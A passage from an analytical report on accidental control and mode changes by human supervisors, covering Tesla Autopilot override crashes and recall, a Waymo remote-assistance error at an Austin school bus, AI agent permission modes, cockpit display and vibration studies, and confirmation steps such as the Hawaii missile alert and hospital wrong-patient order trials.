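Mistaken overrides account for 24 per cent of the relevant crashes but none of the fatal ones. NHTSA analysed 55 of the override crashes in detail and recorded one injury. Its detailed analysis of crashes in which cars hit something in their path found ten deaths and 49 injuries. Running off the road at speed can kill, so the low number of injuries from mistaken overrides is partly luck, but they are not the deadliest problem with Autopilot.

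The 24 per cent figure is also less exact than it looks. The crashes that NHTSA set aside included 131 that it could not classify. If none of these involved a mistaken override, including them would lower the share to 19 per cent. If all of them did, the share would rise to 40 per cent. The true share is probably nearer 19 per cent, since other types of crash were more common among those that NHTSA could classify. Even in the detailed cases, NHTSA inferred what the driver had meant to do, because a data log can record the force on the steering wheel but not whether the driver knew what that force would do.

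Calculating a crash rate from the count requires knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on and how many crashes went unreported. NHTSA found gaps in the data on both. Tesla largely receives crash data only when a crash sets off airbags or similar devices, and the car can send it only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report. A car that scrapes a roadside barrier after a mistaken override could easily be missing from the data.

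Like accident reports, the count leaves out errors that people corrected in time. If drivers made 111,000 mistaken overrides in the period, one in a thousand led to a crash in NHTSA's data, but if they made 1,110, one in ten did. In the first case, drivers already recover well, and the priority might be to reduce the number of overrides. In the second, drivers urgently need a better signal that the automated steering is off.

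The crash data do not measure workload either. NHTSA names driver disengagement, coupled with the system's design, as the key contributor to the override crashes. Disengagement here means that the driver was not sufficiently involved in driving. This sounds more like the volunteers whose minds wandered while they watched a simulated drone than like a pilot entering instructions from air traffic control. But a driver who is writing a text message is also disengaged from driving and may be very busy, so the term covers drivers with too much to do as well as those with too little.

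It may also cover drivers who were looking at the road. Johnson and Pritchett's pilots saw the steep descent but not the wrong mode. Similarly, a driver who wrongly believes Autosteer is on could see the car move towards the line and wait for it to correct itself. With less than five seconds before the crash, a short wait would be enough to stop her from steering away in time, and her crash record would look much like that of a driver who had been asleep.

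NHTSA has stronger evidence of inattention in crashes where cars hit something ahead. In 59 of 109 such cases, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. We cannot simply apply those figures to mistaken overrides, where the danger began when the driver cancelled the steering. A simulator experiment could test the explanations better. It would cancel lane keeping without warning while drivers were looking at the road, leaving cruise control on in some trials and switching it off in others. If drivers corrected the drift sooner when the car slowed down, that would suggest the continuing speed control had misled them.

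### What the recall changed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 for a software update, although it told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's analysis. In its filing, Tesla listed several risks, including that a driver might not realise that Autosteer was cancelled or had never been engaged.

The update gave drivers the option to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk instead of a double pull. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), when this option is on, overriding the steering switches off both Autosteer and the cruise control. The car then slows down more noticeably, which gives the driver a physical sign that she must take over. A mistaken override therefore no longer creates the dangerous combination of cruise control running without Autosteer.

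But the setting is off by default on cars that received the update after sale. The owner has to turn it on in a menu and can turn it off again just as easily. NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The setting therefore adds another mode, because the same tug on the wheel cancels one function or two depending on what somebody, perhaps another member of the household, chose earlier. A driver who has learned to expect the tug to slow the car could be worse off than before the setting existed when driving a car where it does not.

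The rest of the recall dealt mostly with driver attention. It increased monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot, made attention requirements stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. On two models it also enlarged the attention warning and moved it higher on the screen. NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

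By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes of updated cars in the three categories. Five of them (25 per cent) were mistaken overrides. That is almost the same share as before, but with so few crashes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. NHTSA's category covers overrides that cancel Autosteer but leave the cruise control on. The new option prevents these, so the five drivers had presumably not turned it on. If so, the problem was that owners had to turn the protection on themselves, and the crashes are not evidence of whether it works for people who use it.

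NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, nearly 99 per cent of those recalled. This number doesn't measure how many cars are protected against mistaken overrides, because a car can have the update with the option switched off.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for figures that would help, namely the distance driven with and without Autopilot and a weekly count of cars with the option active. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire first reply confidential, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024). The requests were part of a follow-up investigation that NHTSA opened on 25 April 2024 to judge whether the recall had been adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists mode confusion as one of the investigation's subjects. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or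 published a conclusion.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote supervisors of robotaxis see the car through a screen and, unlike the driver of a partly automated car, can't feel it move. Their usual job is to answer questions. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says its agents advise the car and do not drive it. In rare circumstances, some US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour to leave a traffic lane, but the company told Congress that this had never happened outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Agents with so little direct control have few chances to press the wrong pedal or lever, but they can still give a wrong answer.

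On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car next sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

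This is a real case of the fifth route to an unintended change, a wrong answer or approval, which none of the six accidents involved. The car had stopped correctly but moved off after the agent gave it false information. The agent presumably did not mean to send it past children boarding a bus.

The preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "no". The agent may have meant to press "yes", which would be a slip, or may have believed that the signals were off. The error may also have come from the question's wording, which combined two conditions: that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are active. The correct answer is "no" if either condition is false, so an agent who checked only one could answer sincerely and be wrong. The question also does not mention that the car may drive on after a "no". The agent may have known this from training, but then the safe answer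 depended on remembering it.

Other drivers could also have influenced the agent, since four had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, but it is unclear whether the agent saw them. The account does not include how many other requests the agent was handling, how long the agent took to answer or what the camera showed, so it provides no evidence for or against high workload as a cause of the error.

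The software, rather than the agent, may have been the main problem. By the time the NTSB announced its investigation in January 2026, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen citations for passing school buses in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had already updated its software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. The defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, so some violations could have happened without a wrong answer from a person. Waymo's cars can also reject an agent's suggestion, but the car in this case did not.

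Still, the agent's answer mattered in the January case if the car would have stayed where it was after a "yes". It probably would have, because there was otherwise little reason for the question. The car's system evidently had some evidence of a school bus. When such evidence conflicts with a person's answer, a design that waits for a second opinion would be safer than one that accepts the first.

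The NTSB investigation could take 12 to 14 months from its start in January 2026, so its conclusions may not come before early 2027. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's recall worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the cars improved, the agents improved or the cars stopped sending requests to the agents.

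### How busy are the agents?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with six robots in the earlier example. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

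The ratio of 43 cars per agent is a poor measure of workload by itself, because agents answer requests rather than watch all 43 cars at once. By the fan-out formula, an agent could manage 43 cars if each request took 30 seconds and each car then ran for 21 minutes without help. Whether that is realistic depends on how often the cars need help.

Waymo's ride figures give a rough idea of the possible range. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provides about 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per agent-hour. The table shows what this would mean for different rates of requests for help.

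| How often a car asks for help | Requests per agent per hour | Time spent answering, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Once per ride | 34 | 17 minutes |
| Once in 10 rides | 3.4 | 1.7 minutes |
| Once in 100 rides | 0.34 | 10 seconds |

On these assumptions, the average agent would rarely be overloaded and might well be bored. But the 70 include a team that responds to collisions and police, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary questions. Requests also come in bunches. School buses run at the same hours in the same places, so an agent may have three questions waiting at 7:55 a.m. and none at noon.

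Even careful agents would make some mistakes. If cars requested help on one in ten of 400,000 weekly rides, agents would answer 40,000 requests a week, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 40 wrong answers. Most would probably delay a passenger or have no effect. How many could cause harm depends on what the cars request help with, which is a reason to count errors separately for requests where a wrong answer lets a car move into danger.

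In February 2026 the US senator Ed Markey asked seven companies that operate automated vehicles how often people had to intervene, where the staff worked and how long the connection to a vehicle took (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He has since asked NHTSA to investigate the industry. Much of the political concern has been about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving the work to the United States would not have prevented that error.

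### Intervening when nothing is wrong

The Waymo agent let a car go when it should have stayed. A remote supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and intervene when a car would have managed without her. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), from Coventry University, describes an experiment on such interventions, in which participants supervised automated vehicles on a display that showed how likely each one was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer showed how long it had been stationary, and after ten seconds a visual alert appeared. In some trials, the experimenters removed the alert.

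Participants were more likely to intervene when there was no alert, although the Coventry researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. The researchers think people feel pressure to do something about a stopped vehicle, and that clear information about the system's state reassures them that they can leave it alone.

That is plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation. People who knew that an alert would come after ten seconds could wait for it before deciding, and some vehicles would have moved off in the meantime. Without the alert, they had to choose their own moment and may have chosen an earlier one. The timing of the interventions could help separate these explanations. If the extra interventions came mostly in the first ten seconds, participants had probably been using the alert as a signal to start thinking about the vehicle. Extra interventions after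 ten seconds would fit reassurance better.

Fewer interventions are also an improvement only if operators still help the vehicles that need it. Suppose 100 vehicles stop and 10 of them need help. An operator who intervenes in 30, including all 10, makes 20 unnecessary interventions. If another operator intervenes in 12, and only 5 of those needed help, she makes 7 unnecessary interventions but leaves 5 vehicles stranded. A display can make people more reluctant to act without making them better at telling which vehicles need help. An evaluation of the Coventry alert therefore has to count both unnecessary interventions and missed ones.

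These interventions were deliberate, so they are unintended control changes only in the same borderline sense as the wrong answer about the school bus. But people with less information intervened more in this experiment, so removing information from a busy screen does not necessarily make people do less.

### Permission modes in AI agents

Users of AI coding agents and computer-use agents are supervisors too. A coding agent writes and runs programs at a user's request, and a computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. These agents often have permission modes, which set what they may do without asking. A cautious mode might only let the agent read files and propose a plan, or make it ask before each change, while a freer mode lets it edit files or run commands without approval.

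This allows the same kind of mode error as the early text editor that destroyed a manuscript. Suppose a programmer believes her agent is in a mode that asks before each command, and tells it to clear out the old test files. She expects a list to check. If the agent is in the freer mode, it deletes the files at once, perhaps including one she needed.

She could get into the wrong mode in several ways. If one key steps through the modes, an extra press selects the next one. She might also choose the mode that gives the agent more freedom for a tedious job and forget to switch back, as the robot supervisor forgot the robot outside the clinic. With several agents in separate windows, each in its own mode, she could mistake one window's mode for another's.

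If a user makes an agent more cautious by mistake, the error is easy to notice because the agent stops and waits for an approval the user did not expect to give. The opposite error is harder to notice because its main sign is the absence of an approval request, which a user busy in another window is likely to overlook.

The evidence that people make this particular error seems to be anecdotal at best. The reasons for expecting it come from text editors, cockpits and cars, and one user's story of pressing the wrong key would show only that it can happen. Developers could measure it more directly by counting in their logs how often users switch to a freer mode and back within a few seconds, or stop the agent straight after its first unapproved action. Some of those users will have changed their minds, so the developers would also have to ask a sample of them what they had meant to do.

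## Do better displays help people notice a mode change?

A programmer who gives a coding agent an order in the wrong mode can often see the mode on her screen if she looks. The pilots who missed the unwanted climb in Pizziol's simulator also had an indication in front of them. According to Decision Research, people can use such an indication only if they know where to find it, pay attention to it, interpret it correctly and combine it with what they know about the automation. It treats poor knowledge and poor information as separate causes of automation surprise, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. A better display may make a mode change easier to see, but pilots would still have to learn how altitude capture works.

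Some researchers judged displays by counting errors or missed mode changes. Others measured where people looked, how busy they felt or which display they liked, and any of these can improve while people miss just as many changes.

### Modes the user has to hold

A typist can feel that she is typing capitals while she holds down the Shift key, but with Caps Lock on she has to remember it or look for a light. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested this difference with a text editor that had one mode for inserting text and another for moving the cursor. In one version, users pressed one key to start inserting and another to stop. In the other, they held down a foot pedal to stay in insert mode. Each version came with and without a visual signal, which turned the whole screen dark pink in insert mode.

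Twelve experts in the editor and twelve novices used all four combinations. They had to insert a word after every capitalised word in a document while a second computer interrupted them. It showed a new digit every 4.5 seconds on average and beeped faster and faster until they used its mouse to click the matching button.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors. The pedal accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in the number of errors, depending on how strictly Sellen and colleagues defined an error, and the pink screen for 4 to 5 per cent. Among experts who used the pedal, the pink screen did not reduce errors further. The pedal also helped people resume editing sooner after an interruption, but the pink screen had no measurable effect on that delay. A whole screen changing colour is about as conspicuous as a visual signal can be, so small size is probably not the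 only reason ordinary mode labels work poorly.

In a second experiment, Sellen and colleagues compared the pedal that people had to hold down with one that stayed in position by itself. People had a clearer sense of the mode with the held pedal, so the advantage seems to come from the effort of keeping the mode active, not simply from using a foot.

The pedal did cause a new kind of error: users sometimes typed a cursor command a fraction of a second before the pedal came up, so the letter went into the text. Sellen and colleagues did not count these as mode errors if the gap was under 200 milliseconds, because the user knew the mode and had only mistimed the movement. That is reasonable for a study of mode awareness, but with a control that cuts off fuel, mistiming the movement would matter as much as mistaking the mode.

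When the experts were unsure of the mode, they pressed the escape key, which always returned the editor to cursor mode and only caused a beep if it was already there. This let them reach a known mode without finding out which one was active. A pilot can't do this with a button that switches back and forth between two modes, like the one on the A320 panel, because the result of pressing it depends on the current mode, which the pilot is unsure about.

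On the delivery robots, "manual" could be made to stay active only while the supervisor squeezes a trigger on the joystick. Letting go would restore the obstacle stop, so she could not forget to turn it back on. But this works only for brief modes that the operator chooses. A pilot can't hold down a pedal for a four-hour cruise, and holding it would not help the pilot notice if the autopilot changed modes by itself. An accidental release must also be safe. If the supervisor's grip slips while she is steering a robot away from a trench, the robot should stop and wait instead of resuming its old route.

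### Sound and vibration

Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere. In a 1986 study that Sellen and colleagues describe, Monk gave each keystroke a sound that depended on the mode and reduced mode errors by a third. The sound came only after a keypress, so it could not warn users before the first wrong keystroke, but it could have reminded them of the mode while they were typing correctly or stopped them after one wrong key. Sellen and colleagues suggest a continuous tone instead, which would let people check the mode before acting. This difference matters a great deal for an engine control, because the first wrong movement may do the damage.

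Cockpits are already noisy, however, and busy pilots can miss alarms that are clearly audible. Sklar and Sarter's *Good Vibrations* (1999) tested vibration instead. It compared three ways of indicating unexpected changes in cockpit automation during simulated flight: visual cues, a vibration on the wrist, and both together. Pilots with visual cues alone noticed 83 per cent of the changes, according to Ohio State News' *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots*, while pilots in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two for one event, and by about a second for most others.

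These pilots did much better with visual cues than Pizziol's pilots, only two of whom noticed the unwanted climb. They may have been watching for changes because they knew they had to respond to them. The experiment could underestimate the benefit of vibration, because a pilot who expects no change has more to gain from it. It could also overestimate the benefit, because a pilot might get used to the vibration over months of ordinary flying and stop noticing it.

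The vibration worked just as well when pilots had other visual tasks to do, and it did not interfere with those tasks. But Ohio State News reports that pilots sometimes missed it while using that arm for something else, such as moving the controls. This is a weakness in a device meant to catch accidental control changes, because the hand that has just moved the wrong lever is busy. Researchers working with simulated drones also found that people can fail to notice when a vibration changes from one pattern to another. It may be safer to use vibration to make someone look at the display than to signal many modes with different patterns.

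Nikolic and Sarter tried visual cues at the edge of pilots' vision and thought them promising too. The cues rely on pilots noticing a light or movement without looking straight at it. Ordinary mode labels are poorly placed because they are words that have to be read, yet they usually lie outside the centre of the pilot's gaze.

Designers also have to decide which changes should set off a cue. Sklar and Sarter tested changes that the pilot had not commanded. Limiting vibration to these would keep it rare but miss many unintended control changes, because the software processes them as ordinary commands. If a pilot brushes the go-around switch with his wrist, as the first officer of Atlas Air 3591 probably did, the software registers a command for go-around mode. To catch such slips, the wrist device would also have to vibrate after commanded changes, and pilots would feel it many times on every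 flight. As a compromise, designers could limit vibration to changes that are unusual in the current phase of flight, such as entering go-around mode at 6,000 feet.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested vibration with people who supervised self-driving cars and drones. Eighteen students and research staff watched simulated vehicles on three large monitors, wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, or did both. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on the one they were supervising, and the vest vibrated at points matching the vehicles' directions. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

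People rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone. For cars, the average rating was 21.3 with the screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone, and 25.5 with both. For drones, it was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the screens. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues report the ratings but not how often people gave the right directions, and they mention research in which this type of rating reflected confidence more than knowledge. Participants also felt more aware with the screens off than on, which is odd. The vest may have been the better source, since it picked out the dangerous vehicles and participants only had to remember where it had vibrated. Or they may have felt sure because they had nothing else to check the vest against. Knowing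 how accurate their directions were would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about mode changes because none of the vehicles changed mode. A sound marked the start of every hazard, even when participants used only the screens, so the vest did not have to attract their attention. Participants also had no time limit and no other task.

### Showing what the autopilot controls

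Mode labels can also be hard to interpret. A Boeing 777 pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling airspeed first reads the autothrottle label at the top of the main flight display. "SPD" means the autothrottle is controlling speed. "HOLD" and "THR" mean it is engaged but not controlling speed, so she has to read another label to find out whether the autopilot is doing so by raising or lowering the nose. If that label is "FLCH SPD" or "VNAV SPD", she has to check a third indication to make sure the autopilot is on.

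One proposed redesign keeps the labels but draws a green border around each value that the automation controls. The pilot already looks at the airspeed regularly, so she no longer needs to check the labels separately to see whether the automation is controlling it. Twelve qualified pilots and eight aerospace professionals tried both designs in five simulated situations, where they had to call out changes in speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, they looked at each point for a shorter time and reported a lower workload. Their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, did not differ significantly in size between the designs.

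A shorter look could mean that people understood the display faster, as its designers think, but it doesn't show that they noticed more mode changes. The experimenters recorded when participants called out mode changes, which could have shown whether they did, but the published results cover only gaze, pupil size and workload.

The borders would probably help with only some mode errors. They could help a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is holding her speed when it isn't, although she would have to notice that a border is missing, which is harder than noticing one that has appeared. They would help less for the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator, who confused two ways of controlling the descent. The automation was controlling the descent in both modes, so a border around the same value would look the same.

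Professional pilots liked the general idea of the borders but strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound. Their objection deserves some weight because they know how much they already have to listen to in the cockpit and on the radio. But preferences are a poor guide to which design reduces errors. In the text editor experiment, the pedal reduced the experts' errors, yet of the ten experts who gave a clear ranking, five preferred the pedal versions and five preferred the keyboard versions. Eight of the 11 novices preferred the pedal, perhaps because they had no old habits to give up.

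### Explaining what the automation will do next

A display could also show what the automation is about to do and why, so people can expect the change. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. The software automated one of the tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high, and gave the task back when the workload was low.

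In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, so the aviator could see a change coming. The experimenters also varied who made the change. The software switched the task by itself in forced handovers, while in voluntary ones it coloured a switch red or green as a suggestion and the aviator decided. The table gives some of the averages, and higher is better in every row except the last.

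| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of coming events (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Response to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
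| Self-rated workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The measure in the first row is the closest to mode awareness. The experimenters froze the screen and asked questions such as which tasks had been automated at any time in the last round. Aviators scored 0.84 on average with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. As in the pedal experiment, people knew more about a state they had put the system in themselves. But aviators could turn a suggestion down, so the higher score may partly reflect having fewer changes to remember. With voluntary handovers, aviators also did somewhat worse on questions about what was on the screen at that moment.

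The conclusions about the panel are much harder to accept because the study's own averages do not support most of them. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, worsened multitasking and monitoring, and impaired prediction. They recommend leaving such information off the display by default in demanding flight. But the averages for multitasking, warning lights and prediction were better with the panel, and the aviators' workload ratings hardly differed. Only understanding was worse, mostly with forced handovers.

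The contradiction may have arisen because the researchers combined ten measures into a single test of workload. Such a test can show that two conditions differ without showing which is better, so one can misread the direction of the difference. The scores in the table might also have the wrong sign. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the experiment is not a good reason to hide information from a busy pilot. It is not a strong reason to show more either, because one of the prediction questions was about when the next workload questionnaire would appear, which is unrelated to what the automation will do.

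Vogl and colleagues also found that aviators spent less time watching an automated task after a voluntary handover, and took this as a sign of well-judged trust. The difference was statistically reliable only for the fuel task. The automation was designed to perform at about 80 to 85 per cent, so some watching was sensible. Watching less is an improvement only if people still catch the automation's errors, which the experiment did not test.

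The study also did not count accidental changes, which voluntary handovers could make more frequent. The software suggested automating a task when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded, so she had to operate an extra switch when she was busiest. The crew of the John S. McCain made an accidental change in a similar situation, when they sent steering to the wrong console while trying to relieve an overloaded helmsman.

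### Warning before the autopilot lets go

Eric Geiselman and colleagues also propose a voluntary handover when an autopilot disconnects, as AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* reports. The rules require a warning after the autopilot has disengaged, which Geiselman compares to a pilot suddenly throwing up his hands and telling the other pilot that it's her plane now. The researchers argue that the warning should come first, and that the autopilot should keep control until the pilot acknowledges having it.

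The argument comes from an analysis of two 2009 crashes, of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo and an Air France flight off Brazil. Geiselman thinks the design creates unnecessary emergencies by surprising pilots when they are already busy. AVweb reports that his team, which includes pilots and flight instructors, thinks manufacturers could make the change affordably with existing technology.

Some failures leave no time for an advance warning. On the Air France flight, ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot no longer had a reliable airspeed reading. It could perhaps have held the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady for a few seconds, but it could not safely have kept flying as before until a pilot responded. An advance warning is useful only if the autopilot can keep flying safely until the pilot has noticed the warning, understood it and taken the controls.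 In Pizziol's simulator, half the pilots took more than 18 seconds just to press a button after the autopilot disconnected.

The objection does not apply to every disconnection. In that simulator, the speed had to rise through the last few knots before the autopilot disconnected, so software could have given an earlier warning. A sensible rule would be to warn early when the automation is approaching a limit it can measure, and immediately when it has lost something it needs. Designers would also have to decide what happens if nobody acknowledges the warning. An autopilot that waits indefinitely could fly an aircraft into the ground with an unconscious pilot, while one that disconnects after ten seconds would recreate the original problem with only ten seconds' warning.

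Requiring an acknowledgement would be a bad idea when the person starts the change, because a driver who swerves to avoid a child can't wait to confirm that she wants to take over the steering. In a Tesla, a clear signal right after the change, such as the optional slowdown the company added in its recall, is more practical.

### Which designs work for busy people?

The held pedal and the wrist vibration have the best evidence, because both reduced errors or missed changes while people had something else to do. The text editor experiment interrupted people more often than most real jobs do, but a wrong letter is much less serious than a wrong altitude. The pilots with wrist vibrators did more realistic work. The Army aviators were probably the busiest, but their experiment measured awareness of past automation, not whether they noticed a change when it happened.

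The evidence is less clear on whether a better display helps busy people more than others. The wrist vibration worked about as well with extra visual tasks as without them. The designers of the green borders thought that the existing labels were good enough in their quietest situation and that the borders would be most useful when workload was high. A proper test would have to give the same people both displays at low and high workload and count the mode changes they missed.

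Held modes are common in ordinary equipment. For example, pilots hold down a button to transmit on the radio and return to listening when they release it. Many airliners shake the control column to warn of a stall, but neither vibration nor the green borders appear to have become a standard signal for mode changes. Cockpits still usually show modes in a row of text labels. The basic layout has hardly changed in decades, although modern flight guidance systems typically have more than 20 modes.

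Retraining is one likely reason for this. A pilot who has relied on the same labels for thousands of hours may at first be slower with a better display, and an airline may have to operate both versions for years. The designers of the green borders kept the old labels partly to limit retraining. The A320's modified vertical speed display was a similarly small change.

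## Do confirmation steps stop accidental changes?

A better display helps only if the supervisor looks at it, whereas a confirmation step makes her respond before the system carries out a command. If she pressed "release" for robot 4 when she meant robot 3, a box that reads "Release robot 4?" gives her a chance to notice the wrong number and cancel. She already knows which robot she meant, so the box only needs to name the one she selected.

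With a mistake, there is no such mismatch. The supervisor who releases robot 1 towards the hidden motorcycle is sure of her decision, so she will confirm it if prompted.

Mode errors also come from a wrong belief, but the belief is about the machine, and the software has the information to correct it. Suppose the switch is set to "all" and she presses "release", meaning to release only robot 2. She will answer yes to "Are you sure?" but probably no to "Release robots 2 and 5?". A confirmation step can therefore catch a mode error if it states the effect of the command. It can't catch an error caused by a wrong belief about the road, because the software has no information about the motorcycle either.

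### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, officials first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button on a drop-down menu, which would have been a slip.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, came to a different view. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the commissioners that the night supervisor ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing the day shift a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but, contrary to the script, also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the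 live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together, then clicked "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He later told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he had been "100 percent sure" the threat was real.

The better explanation is that the officer mistook the drill for a real event. He correctly remembered a sentence that should not have been in the recording, and the state's investigation found that he had confused drills with real events before. Wiley could not rule out that he had known about the drill and picked the wrong alert by accident, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC.

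The prompt would also have been a poor defence against a slip. The software asked the same question before a test as before a live alert, and did not show the message again. An officer who meant to send a test would have expected that question. The agency had also run the drill regularly, and each drill ended with a test message, so its officers had probably confirmed many harmless messages before this one.

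### A trial in hospitals

The best evidence on confirmation steps comes from hospitals, where staff who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. To count these errors, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that someone cancelled and then placed for a different patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the same person had to cancel the order within ten minutes and re-enter it for another patient within the next ten. The researchers checked 223 such events and confirmed that 170 (76 per cent) were wrong-patient orders.

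They then assigned 4,028 staff at random to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as before. In the second, a box showed the patient's name, sex and age, and the user had to click once to confirm them. In the third, the user had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened.

| Confirmation step | Odds of a withdrawn and re-entered order, compared with no step | 95% confidence interval |
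|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Type the patient's details | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Columbia University estimates that the two confirmation steps reduce accidental changes by 16 and 41 per cent. The intervals for these estimates do not overlap, so the difference between the steps is unlikely to be due to chance.

Typing probably works better than clicking because a click is the same movement for every patient. A doctor who has Mrs Jones in mind but Mr Smith's record open can click "confirm" without reading anything. If she has to type the patient's initials, sex and age, she will either look at the record and notice the wrong name, or type Mrs Jones's details, in which case the screen will stay closed even though she wasn't paying attention.

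A user can pass this kind of check by copying the answer from the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar step that asked for the patient's initials and year of birth. The box covered only about three-quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it, so anyone who copied them would pass even with the wrong record open. Near misses at that hospital still fell by 35 per cent, from about six a week to four, but the project lasted only eight weeks and chance could account for some of the fall.

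The same article reports what the typing costs. It added 6.6 seconds to each session in the trial by Adelman and colleagues. In the emergency department it added 6.2 seconds at first, and 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. To see what this buys, suppose that each session contains one order. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 before the trial, and typing prevents 41 per cent of them:

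Errors prevented = 58 × 0.41 = 24

Time spent = 100,000 × 6.6 seconds = 183 hours

That is nearly eight hours of clinical time for each error prevented. The time per error is lower if staff place several orders in a session. Eight hours is little time to spend preventing a death, but a lot to spend stopping an order the doctor would have cancelled a minute later.

The trial cannot separate these cases because its measure only includes errors that somebody noticed and withdrew within ten minutes. Unnoticed errors are more dangerous. Typing the patient's details presumably prevents some of them too, since it can alert a doctor to the wrong record whether or not she would have noticed it later. But it won't help a doctor who has mistaken another patient for Mrs Jones, because she will type Mrs Jones's details correctly and still order the wrong drug for the patient in front of her.

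A related problem affects prompts that ask for a reason. Lambert (2022) tested alerts that asked what condition a drug was for. Staff abandoned an order before completing it and then placed it for another patient 156 times per 100,000 orders before the alerts began, and 276 times after. This increase may not mean that the alerts caught many errors, because they had only a slight effect on withdrawals of completed orders. Those withdrawals should have fallen clearly if the alerts had caught many errors that staff used to correct later.

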